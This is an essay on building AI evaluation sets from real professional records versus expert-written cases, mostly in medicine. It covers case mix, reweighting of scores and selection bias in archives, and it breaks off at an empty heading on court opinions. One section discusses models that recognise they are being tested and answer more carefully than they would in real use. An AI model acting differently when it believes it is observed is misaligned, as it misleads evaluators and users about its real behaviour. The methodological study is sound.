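# Choosing Between Real Professional Records and Newly Written Expert Cases for AI Evaluation

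## Test cases and the two places they come from

To evaluate an AI system's professional judgment, test builders give it a set of test cases and score its answers. Each case consists of the material shown to the system, a question, and a standard for scoring the answer. Cases come from two main sources. Test builders adapt record-derived cases from documents that professionals produced in their work, such as clinical notes, court filings, incident reports or closed case files. Practitioners write authored cases from their knowledge and experience. Most of the published work on choosing between the two concerns medicine, where researchers have argued about it for a decade, first over symptom checkers (websites and apps that suggest what may be wrong and where to seek care) and then over large language models.

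### One patient, written up twice

*Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015) tested 23 symptom checkers with 45 short authored cases. One describes, in five sentences, a 67-year-old woman with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways, whose breathing has worsened over three days. She coughs more often and brings up green sputum, has had a mild fever for the same three days, and needs her rescue inhaler more than before. She has also smoked heavily for decades. Almost every detail suggests an infection on top of the COPD, and none counts against it.

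Now suppose her family doctor had asked a lung specialist for advice through the hospital's messaging system. An invented but ordinary message might read: "67F COPD, more SOB since weekend, 3rd pred course this yr. Daughter says not using spacer. Also wants knee injected. OK to step up inhalers or do you want to see her?" The attached chart has two conflicting medication lists, a page about a fractured wrist and no temperature reading.

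The message leaves out the fever and the sputum, perhaps because she had neither or because nobody asked. A reader has to know that "SOB" means shortness of breath and "pred" a steroid tablet. The knee may matter, though it looks irrelevant, because she is already on steroids and the injection may contain another one. The right answer is also less certain than it is for the vignette. The author of a vignette like the first one usually starts from a disease and describes a patient who has it, so the right diagnosis is "already known by definition", as *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* puts it. The message comes with, at best, a specialist's reply, which is one colleague's opinion formed without seeing the patient.

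In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark (a shared set of test cases for comparing models) on a hundred cases from real consultations in which doctors wrote to specialists. They say that, unlike vignettes edited for clarity and completeness, their cases keep the uncertainty, missing context and distraction of the originals. This is their description of their own work, but it is plausible because a doctor writing to a specialist wants help and has no test in mind.

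A vignette is a short written description of a situation, taken from a real record or newly written by an expert. Painter, Hayhoe and colleagues (2022) argue in *Online Symptom Checkers* that evaluation standards should specify where vignettes come from, because clinicians who imagine a patient tend to describe a textbook case of the disease. They also show why the reference answer, which scorers compare responses against, often has to be a range. In their example, the reference answer for a patient with ear pain is to see a family doctor within three weeks, but the symptom checker recommends seeing a pharmacist within one. That advice does not match the reference answer but may be perfectly safe. Scoring free-text responses requires a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. Wu and colleagues had specialists rate 4,249 possible actions, some as specific as ordering a urine test, across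 their hundred cases, so that a response can lose marks for recommending something harmful or omitting something necessary.

To turn the family doctor's message into a test case, the builder has to choose a decision point, the moment at which the record breaks off and the model has to judge. The builder also has to de-identify the record by removing or altering whatever could reveal who the patient is. Some builders go further and change the age, the dates, the family and the test values until the case matches no real person, while keeping the clinical problem. The result is a reconstructed case, which falls between the two pure types because the problem comes from practice and many of the details come from whoever rewrote it.

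### What "real" refers to

Builders across this range call their cases real. The word can refer to the document, the professional problem, the wording, or the distribution (how often each kind of case occurs). A set can be real in one of these respects and artificial in the other three.

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) uses real, de-identified patient records, but a language model writes the questions and answers, which spares clinicians from updating the set by hand. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes what it calls "authentic patient cases" from published case reports, which 239 physicians helped to rework into multi-step scenarios with the aid of AI. The patients' problems are real, but the wording was written for a journal and then reworked. Doctors also tend to publish reports about unusual patients, so the mix of cases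 is unlikely to resemble that of a clinic. *LLMEval-Med* (2025) has "real-world" in its subtitle and combines questions from health records with scenarios that experts designed.

Real wording can also come from sources other than professional documents. For *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (2024), Kopka, Napierala and colleagues took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe their symptoms to doctors, and changed little beyond typing errors and units of measurement. They then filled quotas so that the mix of complaints matched what people enter into symptom checkers.

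These distinctions matter when someone argues for records in general. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), who built the medical evaluation suite MedHELM, write that health records contain ambiguities, inconsistencies and specialist shorthand that synthetic data cannot replicate. "Cannot" is strong, since an expert who took the time could add much of this by hand. The argument also concerns only documents and wording, and a hundred authentic, messy charts from one intensive care unit would still be a poor guide to a family practice.

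### Representative and systematic design

The psychologist Egon Brunswik worked on the problem of distribution long before anyone tested software this way. In his account, people judge something they cannot observe, such as whether an illness is an emergency, from cues they can observe, such as pain or age. These cues correlate imperfectly with the hidden condition, and they also correlate with one another. To preserve those correlations, Brunswik proposed representative design, in which the researcher samples test situations from the setting to which the result should apply. In the usual alternative, systematic design, the researcher picks a few features and varies them deliberately.

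Kopka and colleagues illustrate the difference with chest pain. Chest pain with shortness of breath most likely means a heart attack in an 85-year-old and a panic attack in a 20-year-old. Suppose a tester changes "85" to "20" in the older patient's description and leaves the rest alone. The new patient is 20 but has an old person's medication list, blood pressure and history of heart disease, a combination that almost no doctor sees. If the tester then pairs every age with every symptom equally often, age and illness are no longer correlated in the test set, and a judge who sensibly relies on that link gets no credit for it.

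The overall score also changes with the case mix, which is the proportion of each kind of case in the set. If cases of kind *k* make up a share *w*ₖ of the set and the model gets a fraction *a*ₖ of them right, the score is a weighted average, the sum of *w*ₖ × *a*ₖ over all kinds. In a made-up example, a model is right on 95% of older chest-pain patients and 55% of younger ones, and 90% of a clinic's chest-pain patients are older. The model is right 91% of the time in the clinic but scores 75% on a test with equal numbers of each group. Both scores are correct, but only the 91% is an estimate of how the model would perform in the clinic.

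Earlier experiments with people suggest that how test cases are selected can change the judgments people make about them. Someone with pain of ten out of ten goes to the emergency department for that reason alone, but someone with pain of two starts to weigh other things, so a tester who lowers the pain score may be studying a different way of deciding. According to Kopka and colleagues, some effects found with artificial material disappeared or reversed with representative material, which also predicted behaviour in the field better. The experiments with people don't show whether language models switch strategies in the same way, but Kopka and colleagues also found that the models' scores and ranking changed with the kind of vignette.

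Systematically designed cases make results easier to explain. When several cues vary together, as they do in real cases, nobody can tell which caused an error. For this reason, Wu and colleagues had physicians make 1,000 variants of the hundred consultation cases, changing details that should not affect the right course of action. Every model did worse on the variants, a weakness that an unaltered sample of consultations could not have isolated.

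Taking cases from records doesn't guarantee a representative set either. Some researchers tested symptom checkers on the records of emergency department patients instead of invented vignettes. Everyone in those records had already decided to go to the hospital, but symptom checkers are for people who are still deciding. The sampling frame, the list of records from which a builder can draw, left out those who stayed at home. The clinicians who wrote the notes may also have filtered or rephrased what the patients told them.

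### What the test is for

Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, advise evaluators to settle the use and the target population before they choose any vignettes. Four purposes are common, and they make different demands:

- To estimate performance in use, the builder needs cases from the setting in question, in roughly the proportions that occur there.
- To check a defined rule or skill, such as lowering a drug dose when the kidneys fail, the builder needs cases that differ in the relevant feature and little else, with a settled answer to each.
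- To find rare, dangerous failures, the builder needs many cases from the areas where an error would do serious harm, however seldom they come up.
- To check that a model trained on synthetic data has learned the judgment and not the habits of its generator (the model that wrote the training data), the builder needs cases in which the generator had no part.

The first and third conflict. If a dangerous presentation occurs once in a thousand consultations, a random sample of a hundred has about one chance in ten of including it. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* makes the same objection to random sampling, which can miss rare critical conditions while collecting many common, similar cases. One remedy is to look for past failures. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, from September 2025, used vignettes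 based on real patients whose incorrect triage (the decision on how urgently they needed care) had led to a report to the authorities. The symptom checker was 91% accurate on these hard cases, which is useful to know but doesn't estimate its accuracy in an ordinary week.

The fourth purpose, checking whether a model has learned the habits of the generator that wrote its training data, is newer and easier to get wrong. Suppose a generator tends to put the decisive symptom in the last sentence. A model trained on its output can learn to rely on the last sentence and will then do well on any test the same generator wrote. Real records can expose this shortcut, and so can authored cases if the experts drafted them without the generator's help. A set that pairs real charts with model-written questions may fail to expose it, even though every chart is authentic.

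### From 45 vignettes to professional benchmarks

The set that Semigran and colleagues assembled in 2015 contained 15 emergencies, 15 cases for an ordinary appointment and 15 that people could treat at home. According to *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis*, the vignettes came from teaching materials for health professionals and from a medical website whose content a panel of physicians provided, though later papers often describe them as clinician-written. They are authored cases in the sense that none is based on a particular patient's record, but much of the writing was originally for students. Symptom checkers tested on the set gave the correct diagnosis first in 34% of evaluations. In a later comparison on 43 vignettes, physicians did so in 72.1%.

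Other researchers reused the set or copied the method for years. Kopka and Feufel collect the complaints that followed. The cases are idealised and unambiguous, and clinicians wrote most of them after the fact, with access to examinations and laboratory results that a person at home does not have. Some describe problems for which few people would consult a symptom checker, such as recurring mouth ulcers that the sufferer already recognises. The cases are also divided equally among three levels of urgency, which does not match how often users have emergencies. This last complaint is fair when the overall score is read as a success rate in use, but equal groups are sensible for comparing accuracy at each level of urgency.

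When language models arrived, evaluators turned to material even further from practice. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) describes a field in which most benchmarks came from licensing examinations and scholarly literature, with clinical tasks added more recently. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, found 39 medical benchmarks up to August 2025 and classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as hybrids. Leading models scored between 84% and 90% on the knowledge tests and between 45% and 69% on the practice tests. The benchmarks differ in task and scoring as well as in material, so the gap cannot be attributed to the source of the cases. A practice test also need not be built from real records. OpenAI's HealthBench, which is in that group, uses 5,000 simulated clinical conversations and scoring criteria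 from 262 physicians.

Use of both sources has since grown. OpenAI got the tasks for HealthBench Professional and for GDPval, which covers a range of occupations, from practitioners. In MedHELM, 12 of the 13 new benchmarks use health records. Bedi and colleagues keep 14 of the suite's 35 datasets private to protect patients and to prevent contamination, which means a model's prior exposure to test cases or their answers, usually through its training data.

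The best-known figure in this debate, which also appears in the MedHELM paper, is that only 5% of evaluations of language models in medicine used real health-record data. Gong and colleagues cite the same share but use the slightly broader phrase "real patient care data". The figure is old, covering studies published from January 2022 to February 2024, when many researchers were testing ChatGPT on examination questions.

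Newer counts within single fields are higher. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, published in October 2025, found real patient data in 45 of 187 studies (24.1%) and could not establish the source in another 25.7%. In *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, from February 2026, the share was 32% of 31 studies. *Applications of natural language processing and large language models in sports injury*, from July 2026, counted 17 studies that used simulated questions and six that used "real clinical text", a category that included news reports and social media posts. *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models* gives no share, but it found 196 studies that ran generative models on real health records between January 2023 and November 2024. The 5% figure should therefore be quoted with its date, but the later figures do not establish a fivefold rise, because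 the reviews cover different specialties and define "real" differently.

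## How scores change with the source of the cases

The choice between authored and record-derived cases would depend only on cost and privacy if models scored the same on both. Scores do differ from one set to another, sometimes by more than 40 points, but the sets researchers have compared usually differ in several ways at once. The main difficulty in interpreting these comparisons is telling which difference changed the score.

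### Patient posts against standard vignettes

Kopka and colleagues made the most direct comparison, between 45 Reddit posts and the 45 vignettes that Semigran and colleagues assembled in 2015. No professional wrote the posts, so the study provides only indirect evidence about professional records.

The researchers collected 8,794 posts over two weeks in June 2023 and had 5,388 left after removing duplicates and posts of more than 1,000 characters. They drew from these at random to fill 45 places, with quotas such as five for musculoskeletal pain and one for chest pain. Of the 526 posts they drew, they rejected 423 for reasons such as the writer having already seen a doctor or wanting only general information, and another 58 because the quota was full. Two licensed physicians independently decided whether each case called for emergency care, a non-emergency appointment or self-care, and settled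 disagreements by discussion.

Laypeople, symptom checkers and language models judged the posts. The 198 laypeople, all from the United States, rated 20 posts each. Two students without medical training typed every post into 12 symptom checkers. Five language models of late 2023 (GPT-4, Llama 2, PaLM 2, Pi and Claude 2) received the posts with a fixed prompt. The models also worked through the older vignettes in the same study, but Kopka and colleagues took the vignette results for laypeople and symptom checkers from earlier studies. The percentages of correct answers were as follows.

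| Group and case set | Emergency | Non-emergency | Self-care | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2015 vignettes | 66.7 | 88.0 | 18.7 | 57.8 |
| Language models, patient posts | 50.0 | 95.3 | 6.2 | 67.6 |
| Symptom checkers, 2015 vignettes | 54.4 | 60.6 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| Symptom checkers, patient posts | 75.0 | 76.4 | 46.8 | 67.8 |
| Laypeople, 2015 vignettes | 67.5 | 68.4 | 46.7 | 60.9 |
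| Laypeople, patient posts | 78.6 | 73.2 | 34.6 | 62.4 |

The rankings changed too. Drugs.com was the best symptom checker on the older vignettes but came joint seventh on the posts, while Healthwise and NHS 111 rose from fifth and eighth to joint first. A buyer choosing a symptom checker would therefore have picked a different one depending on the set. Among the models, GPT-4 stayed first, Llama 2 rose from last to second, and Claude 2 dropped from third to last. The models' new order is less reliable, because their accuracies on the posts had a standard deviation of only 2.5 percentage points, or about one case in 45.

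### How much of the change is case mix

The models' overall score rose by almost ten points even though they did worse on emergencies and self-care. That can only happen if the two sets contain different proportions of each kind of case.

The reported percentages are enough to work out those proportions. Five models answered every case, so a level of urgency with *n* cases produced 5*n* answers. For non-emergencies, 95.3% fits 143 correct answers out of 150, or 30 cases. For self-care, 6.15% fits 4 out of 65, or 13 cases. That leaves two emergencies, with 5 correct answers out of 10. The total is 152 out of 225, which matches the reported 67.6%. The same split also reproduces the overall scores of the symptom checkers and the laypeople to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The 2015 set, by contrast, has 15 cases at each level.

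To see what the mix alone does, keep the models' accuracies from the older vignettes and apply them to the new proportions:

(2 × 66.7 + 30 × 88.0 + 13 × 18.7) / 45 = 67.0

If the models' scores at each level of urgency had stayed the same, they would have scored 67.0% on the new mix. They actually scored 67.6%. The same calculation leads to a different conclusion for the other groups.

| Group | 2015 vignettes | 2015 accuracies, new mix | Patient posts |
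|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 57.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 |
| Symptom checkers | 48.9 | 52.0 | 67.8 |
| Laypeople | 60.9 | 62.1 | 62.4 |

Case mix accounts for nearly all of the models' gain and about 3 points of the symptom checkers' 19-point gain. Laypeople's scores changed little.

The mix also makes the models' 67.6% much less impressive than it looks. Two thirds of the posts call for a non-emergency appointment, so a program that always gave this answer would score 66.7%. Out of 225 answers, the five models together got only two more right than that program would. On the older vignettes, the same program would score 33.3%, well below the models' 57.8%.

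Weighting the three levels equally instead gives the models an accuracy of 50.5% on the posts, seven points below their score on the older vignettes. Whether the models did better, worse or equally well on real posts therefore depends on the weights, and the right weights are those of the population that will use the system. The 50.5% is also unstable, because two emergency posts carry a third of the weight.

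The symptom checkers' remaining 16 points are harder to interpret. These products may handle a patient's own words better than a clinician's, but the difference could also come from how the studies were done. Kopka and colleagues counted a post as solved if either of the two students got the right answer from the symptom checker, and the older results came from an earlier study, when the products may have worked differently. The person entering the post also matters a good deal. When the symptom checkers were wrong about a post, they erred on the side of more urgent care 52.5% of the time with one student's entries and 74.0% with the other's.

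Some of the study's conclusions are too strong for a set of 45 cases. Kopka and colleagues infer that laypeople recognise emergencies fairly well and that software should concentrate on helping them identify problems they can treat at home. The claim about emergencies rests on only two posts, however many people rated them. The significance tests account for variation among the people and products tested, but not for chance in which cases entered each set. The study also reports a *z*-value of 359 for the models' gain on non-emergencies. A few hundred answers cannot produce a value that large, so the statistical model probably failed to fit. The finding that the choice of cases can change rankings is better supported, at least for the symptom checkers, than any estimate of how much easier or harder real posts are.

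### Exam questions against clinical text

A much larger gap got more attention in 2026. The American hospital group Mass General Brigham announced in *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* that the best language model scored as high as 92 on medical exams but only 44.8% on BRIDGE, a benchmark made from real clinical text. In *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026), Medical Economics took this to mean that even the strongest model handled fewer than half the tasks.

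The underlying paper supports neither version. In *BRIDGE*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. DeepSeek-R1 had the exam score of 92 and scored 44.2 on BRIDGE, while the 44.8 is Gemini-2.5-Flash's score. This mix-up makes little difference to the size of the gap. The more serious error is treating 44.8 as a share of tasks completed, because the BRIDGE score averages different measures for different kinds of task. The researchers list this averaging as a limitation.

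The average combines scores that vary widely by task, even though all the tasks use clinical text. With no worked examples in the prompt, the best model for each kind of task scored 87.6 on deciding whether one clinical statement follows from another, 70.9 on sorting texts into categories, 34.7 on writing summaries and 9.9 on assigning standard medical codes. A licensing exam has no coding task and offers a few possible answers to each question, whereas a coding system has thousands of codes. Much of the gap between 92 and 44.8 could therefore come from differences in the questions and the marking.

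Another result in the same paper supports this conclusion. Gemini-1.5-Pro's score rose from 43.8 to 55.5 when the prompt included five randomly chosen solved examples. The notes had as many abbreviations as before, so the examples presumably helped by showing the model what kind of answer the scorers wanted, such as which words to mark as a symptom and in what format. Because the shortfall shrank by almost 12 points when the instructions improved, it is a poor measure of how hard the text is to understand.

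BRIDGE contains one comparison in which only the language changes. One of its English tasks also exists in a full Russian translation, with the same questions, answers and scoring. Every model did better in English. No similarly matched comparison exists between exam questions and clinical notes.

### Hospital records with older and newer models

In 2024, the standard evidence that language models fail on real patients came from *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024). The study used 2,400 cases of abdominal pain from MIMIC-IV, a large database of de-identified hospital records. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or inflamed pouches in the bowel wall. A model started with the history of the illness and had to request examinations, laboratory tests and scans until it was ready to give a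 diagnosis.

Three open models from the Llama 2 generation got between 45.5% and 54.9% right. They scored 58.8% to 67.8% when given all the information at the start. On a subset of 80 patients, also with all the information supplied, doctors in training averaged 87.5% and a more senior doctor scored 92.5%.

The patients and models were the same in both conditions, so the loss of 11 to 13 points comes from having to gather the information. That loss is as large as many of the gaps people attribute to real data. Small changes in wording also affected accuracy. Asking for the "primary diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" raised one model's accuracy on pancreatitis by 8.7 points and lowered another's on gallbladder inflammation by 5.2 points.

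These scores are out of date. Even in 2024 they covered only open models, not the strongest ones, because the rules for using MIMIC data at the time kept Hager and colleagues from sending it to commercial models such as GPT-4. Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026), including Hager, built a successor from the same database in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*. It has 10,000 patients and 19 diagnoses, and the model again chooses its own examinations and tests. The larger current models scored 82% to 88%, while a very small one scored 51.3%. The diseases and tools have changed, so the old and new scores are not directly comparable. But the 2024 scores no longer support a general claim that language models cannot handle hospital records.

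The new set's cases are also more clear-cut than those on an ordinary ward. A clinician picked diseases that the available tools could diagnose, and automatic filters then kept only patients with enough evidence on file, which for a heart attack might mean a recorded electrocardiogram. Patients whose doctors never settled on a diagnosis, or did so without the usual test, are less likely to appear. Schwethelm and colleagues also point out that doctors write discharge summaries in retrospect and may leave out distracting observations, rival explanations and the uncertainty they felt at the time. Cases made from these summaries can therefore share the faults that critics find in authored vignettes, even though every patient is real.

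Data restrictions can also mean that different types of model are tested on cases from different sources. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested open models on hospital notes and commercial models on published case reports, because the commercial models generally could not process the private notes. This arrangement is sensible, but any difference between the two sets of scores could come from the models, the texts, or both.

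### Published cases against emergency patients

Published case reports fall between vignettes and hospital charts, and they favour unusual patients. Reese, Danis and colleagues (2024) note in *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis* that these reports have a sophisticated narrative style rarely found in ordinary health records. A natural test is to give a model both published cases and cases of patients who were not chosen for being interesting.

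Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, come close to doing this. Their published cases were clinicopathological conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which an expert reasons through a difficult case before learning the confirmed diagnosis. OpenAI's o1-preview model included the correct diagnosis in its list of possible diagnoses for 78.3% of 143 conferences. When very close diagnoses also counted, it succeeded on 88.6% of the 70 conferences that an earlier study had used to test GPT-4.

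For the unselected patients, the researchers picked 76 people at random from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. They gave the text of the health record to the o1 model, to GPT-4o and to two experienced doctors at three decision points. Two other doctors scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them, and could hardly ever tell. The percentages of patients for whom the answer contained the exact or a very close diagnosis were:

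| Decision point | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| First assessment by a doctor | 72.4 | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6 | 78.9 | 69.7 |

The model scored 7 to 21 points lower on unselected patients than on published cases, depending on the decision point. Most of that variation comes from how much was known at the time. A triage note may contain a complaint and a few measurements, whereas a published case gives the history, examination and test results. The fairest comparison is at admission, where the model was correct on 62 of 76 unselected patients and 62 of 70 published cases. With samples this small, the uncertainty on that 7-point difference is about 11 points either way, so the data are compatible with no difference.

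The study also used different models for the two sets of cases, o1-preview for the published cases and its successor, o1, for the emergency patients, according to its preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024). If o1 is the better model, the true gap between the two sets is wider than it looks. o1-preview could also have scored higher on the published cases because it had seen some of them in training, although it did not do significantly worse on conferences from after its training data ended.

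Scoring was also less consistent for the emergency patients. The two doctors scoring each set gave the same mark to 84% of answers on the published conferences, but to only 54% on the emergency patients. A published conference ends with a confirmed, written diagnosis, whereas an emergency patient may leave with several problems and only a tentative diagnosis, so even careful doctors can disagree about whether an answer is "very close". Some apparent model failures on real patients may therefore reflect uncertainty about the right answer.

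In the paper, the researchers warn that benchmarks made from cases that clinicians have cleaned up may overstate how well models handle messy data. But Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, told Michigan Public, in *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". The emergency results give limited support to Rodman's remark. Any drop caused by messy data alone could be no larger than the 7-point gap at admission, and the model still matched or beat both doctors, who read the same notes. However, the results come from one hospital, and the task was to offer a second opinion on the diagnosis, whereas emergency doctors spend much of their time deciding what to do next.

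In the 2026 study *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, researchers at NYU Langone Health tested three general models and two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. They used 500 exam questions, 500 items from HealthBench, and 100 questions that doctors had put to a language model at work. Gemini 3.1 Pro led on the exam questions with 97.4%, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 94.2%, according to heise online's *Medicine*. On HealthBench, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Gemini, 88.0 to 79.3, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The general models beat the specialised products on all three sources.

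That agreement is useful for a buyer, but it doesn't show whether real questions are harder. AI models graded the exam and HealthBench answers, according to a news report from the medical publisher JMIR, whereas twelve doctors rated the answers to the real questions from 1 to 4. A rating of, say, 3.4 can't be directly compared with an exam score of 97.4%. OpenEvidence has disputed the whole study, alleging a conflict of interest and serious flaws in the method, and has asked the journal to retract it.

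*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used human graders for both sources. It took 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence and 187 from HealthBench, and 149 practising physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. Of the published designs, this is the closest to a controlled comparison. However, a choice between two answers shows only which is better, so the win rates could stay the same even if every system gave poorer answers to the real questions.

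iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a blog post by another vendor, reports that OpenEvidence ranked above the general models on the real questions. Two collections of real questions from working doctors therefore seem to produce opposite rankings. The source of the questions may have contributed, though the model versions and graders also differ. Doctors learn what a product is good at and bring it those questions, so a sample from one product's users is likely to favour that product.

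### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

Authored cases could also inflate a model's score, regardless of their difficulty, if the model detects that they are tests and answers more carefully than it would at work. A tidy vignette that ends with one clear question looks more like an exam item than a clipped message between two colleagues does.

Researchers have begun to measure how well models recognise evaluations. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) uses 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asks a model to classify each one. It collects new evaluation transcripts from each model it studies, so that the model classifies its own behaviour rather than an old log from another system.

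The two groups also differ in format. Of the evaluation transcripts, 315 are chats, many of them short questions and answers, and 98 are coding sessions. The real transcripts include 188 chats and 145 coding sessions. A judge that called every chat a test and every coding session real would be right for 460 of the 746 transcripts, or 62%, compared with 55% for always answering "test". A model could therefore beat chance on the whole collection without noticing anything artificial about the wording, so its results are more informative when measured separately for each format.

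A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) examines this by telling the model its situation. It uses one prompt to say that the model is taking part in an evaluation that researchers may review, and another to say that it is helping a real user in normal operation. An advantage of this approach is that the task stays the same. But only the evaluation prompt includes a request for helpful and accurate answers that follow safety guidelines, and that request could explain a difference in behaviour. The difference would also show only how a model reacts to being told its situation, whereas in an ordinary benchmark the model has to guess.

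Neither design was meant to compare authored patients with patients from records. To do that, researchers would have to present the same clinical problems in both forms, ask the model whether each is a test, and check whether its answers are better on the cases it identifies as tests. Until someone reports such an experiment, test recognition is a plausible source of bias in authored cases, but the size of that bias is unknown.

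### What a fair comparison must hold constant

To learn whether the source itself changes the score, a tester has to keep nearly everything else the same. The tester should run the same version of each model on both sets in the same period, with the same prompt and settings. The question and the answer format should match, to avoid comparing a multiple-choice exam with a free-text summary. The model should have about the same amount of information at the decision point in both sets, and should either receive it or have to ask for it in both. The same graders should mark all the answers against the same rubric, in mixed order and without being told which source a case came from, though the wording may sometimes reveal it.

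The tester also has to decide whether to match the two sets on disease and urgency. If they are matched, any remaining gap in scores reflects the wording, omissions and distractions in the material. If each source keeps its natural mix, the gap also reflects the kinds of patient that each source supplies. Both comparisons are legitimate, and a report that gives accuracy at each level of urgency lets readers make either one. Kopka and colleagues reported accuracy this way, which is why the reweighting above is possible.

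Professionals should also answer both sets of cases. If doctors and models both score lower on the record-derived cases, those cases are harder or their reference answers are less reliable. If only the models score lower, something about those cases is difficult for models in particular. In the Boston emergency department, the doctors' scores rose with the model's as more information arrived, which suggests that the low scores at triage were due more to the limited information than to a weakness specific to the model.

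Most existing sets are too small to reliably detect a difference in scores between sources. If a model is right about 75% of the time and is tested on 45 cases from each source, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about 18 points in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 80% to 70%, a tester needs about 290 cases from each source. Pairing each record with a newly written version of the same problem can reduce that number, because differences in difficulty between diseases then largely cancel out.

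None of the evidence supports a general rule that cases taken from records are harder. Symptom checkers did better on patients' own posts than on textbook-style vignettes, and one also did well on cases in which earlier triage had gone wrong. Records can be easy because professionals have already done much of the work. In the data of Hager and colleagues, 791 of the 957 radiology reports for patients with appendicitis stated that the appendix was dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid. Even the weak models of that period diagnosed appendicitis correctly in 75% to 82% of cases. The same case is much harder if the record stops before the scan.

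## Sampling cases from an archive and correcting for what it leaves out

Records can also be easier or harder than everyday work because of how they got into the archive. Suppose a woman slips on a supermarket's wet floor and hurts her wrist. She may go home and tell nobody. If she complains, the manager may apologise and write nothing down. If he fills in an accident form, the company may throw it away after a few years or refuse to show it to outsiders. A test builder who obtains the forms may pick the longest and most legible ones for the test.

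An archive that is missing some cases still has the same mix as the full set if every kind of case is equally likely to be archived. When that likelihood depends on something that also makes cases hard, the archive misrepresents how hard the full set is. If kind *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of all cases and a fraction *s*ₖ of those reaches the archive, its share of the archive is *w*ₖ × *s*ₖ divided by the sum of *w*ₖ × *s*ₖ over all kinds.

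A hypothetical advice service escalates 10% of its matters to a senior colleague and keeps files only on those. A model gets 20% of the escalated matters wrong and 5% of the rest. A test drawn from the files shows an error rate of 20%, but the rate over all matters is 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 5% = 6.5%.

If the staff also kept files on a random tenth of ordinary matters, the archive would hold 100 escalated files and 90 ordinary ones for every 1,000 matters. The error rate in the archive would then be 12.9%, and counting each ordinary file ten times would bring the estimate back to 6.5%. No weighting can do this when the archive has no ordinary matters at all. The overall error rate could then be anywhere from 2%, if the model makes no mistakes on the unseen matters, to 92%, if it gets them all wrong. Finding out which kinds of case never enter an archive is therefore more urgent than finding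 out which kinds are merely scarce in it.

### Medical archives

Emergency records omit people who stayed at home, and messages to specialists omit the problems that family doctors solved themselves. A doctor with a straightforward case of high blood pressure has no reason to write to a cardiologist, and a doctor whose patient is having a heart attack doesn't send a message and wait for a reply, so these messages leave out both simple and urgent cases. The hundred consultations in the NOHARM benchmark suit a tool that answers doctors' questions to specialists, but they would be a poor sample for a tool that talks to every patient who calls the practice.

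Published case reports go through more rounds of selection. A doctor must consider the patient worth writing about, an editor must agree, and the test builder then chooses among the published reports. Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) describe this last step in unusual detail in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They built VivaBench, in which a model has to question a simulated patient and order tests before giving a diagnosis.

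The selection began with 250,294 case reports from PubMed, a database of medical literature. Simple rules removed reports on topics such as animals, surgical techniques and exceptionally rare diseases, which left about 20,000. A language model then checked each remaining report against five criteria, including rich clinical information, clear diagnostic reasoning and suitability for general practice, and kept the 1,272 that met at least four. After human review, 990 cases remained, or 0.4% of the original reports.

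Some of this filtering favours common conditions, which counteracts the journals' tendency to publish rare cases. But the filtering also introduces other biases. One criterion favours a diagnostic challenge or a missed diagnosis and another favours clear reasoning, so a routine sore throat and an illness nobody ever explained are both unlikely to be selected.

VivaBench's final set draws on 260 journals, but *Cureus* alone supplied 226 cases and the *Journal of Medical Case Reports* another 64. Together they account for 29% of the set, so what these two journals accept strongly influences what the benchmark covers. The mix of specialties is also far from that of everyday medicine. Endocrine and reproductive problems account for 150 cases, respiratory problems for 51, and musculoskeletal problems and pain for only 26. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*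 uses a sample of 50,000 contacts with Germany's medical on-call service. Of these, 23% fell into a group of cold-like complaints such as fever and cough, and another 20% into a group in which lower back pain was the most common complaint. The categories don't match exactly, and people call an on-call service for different reasons than doctors write case reports. Even so, VivaBench provides little evidence of how well a model handles coughs and back pain.

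### Court opinions and the disputes that settle

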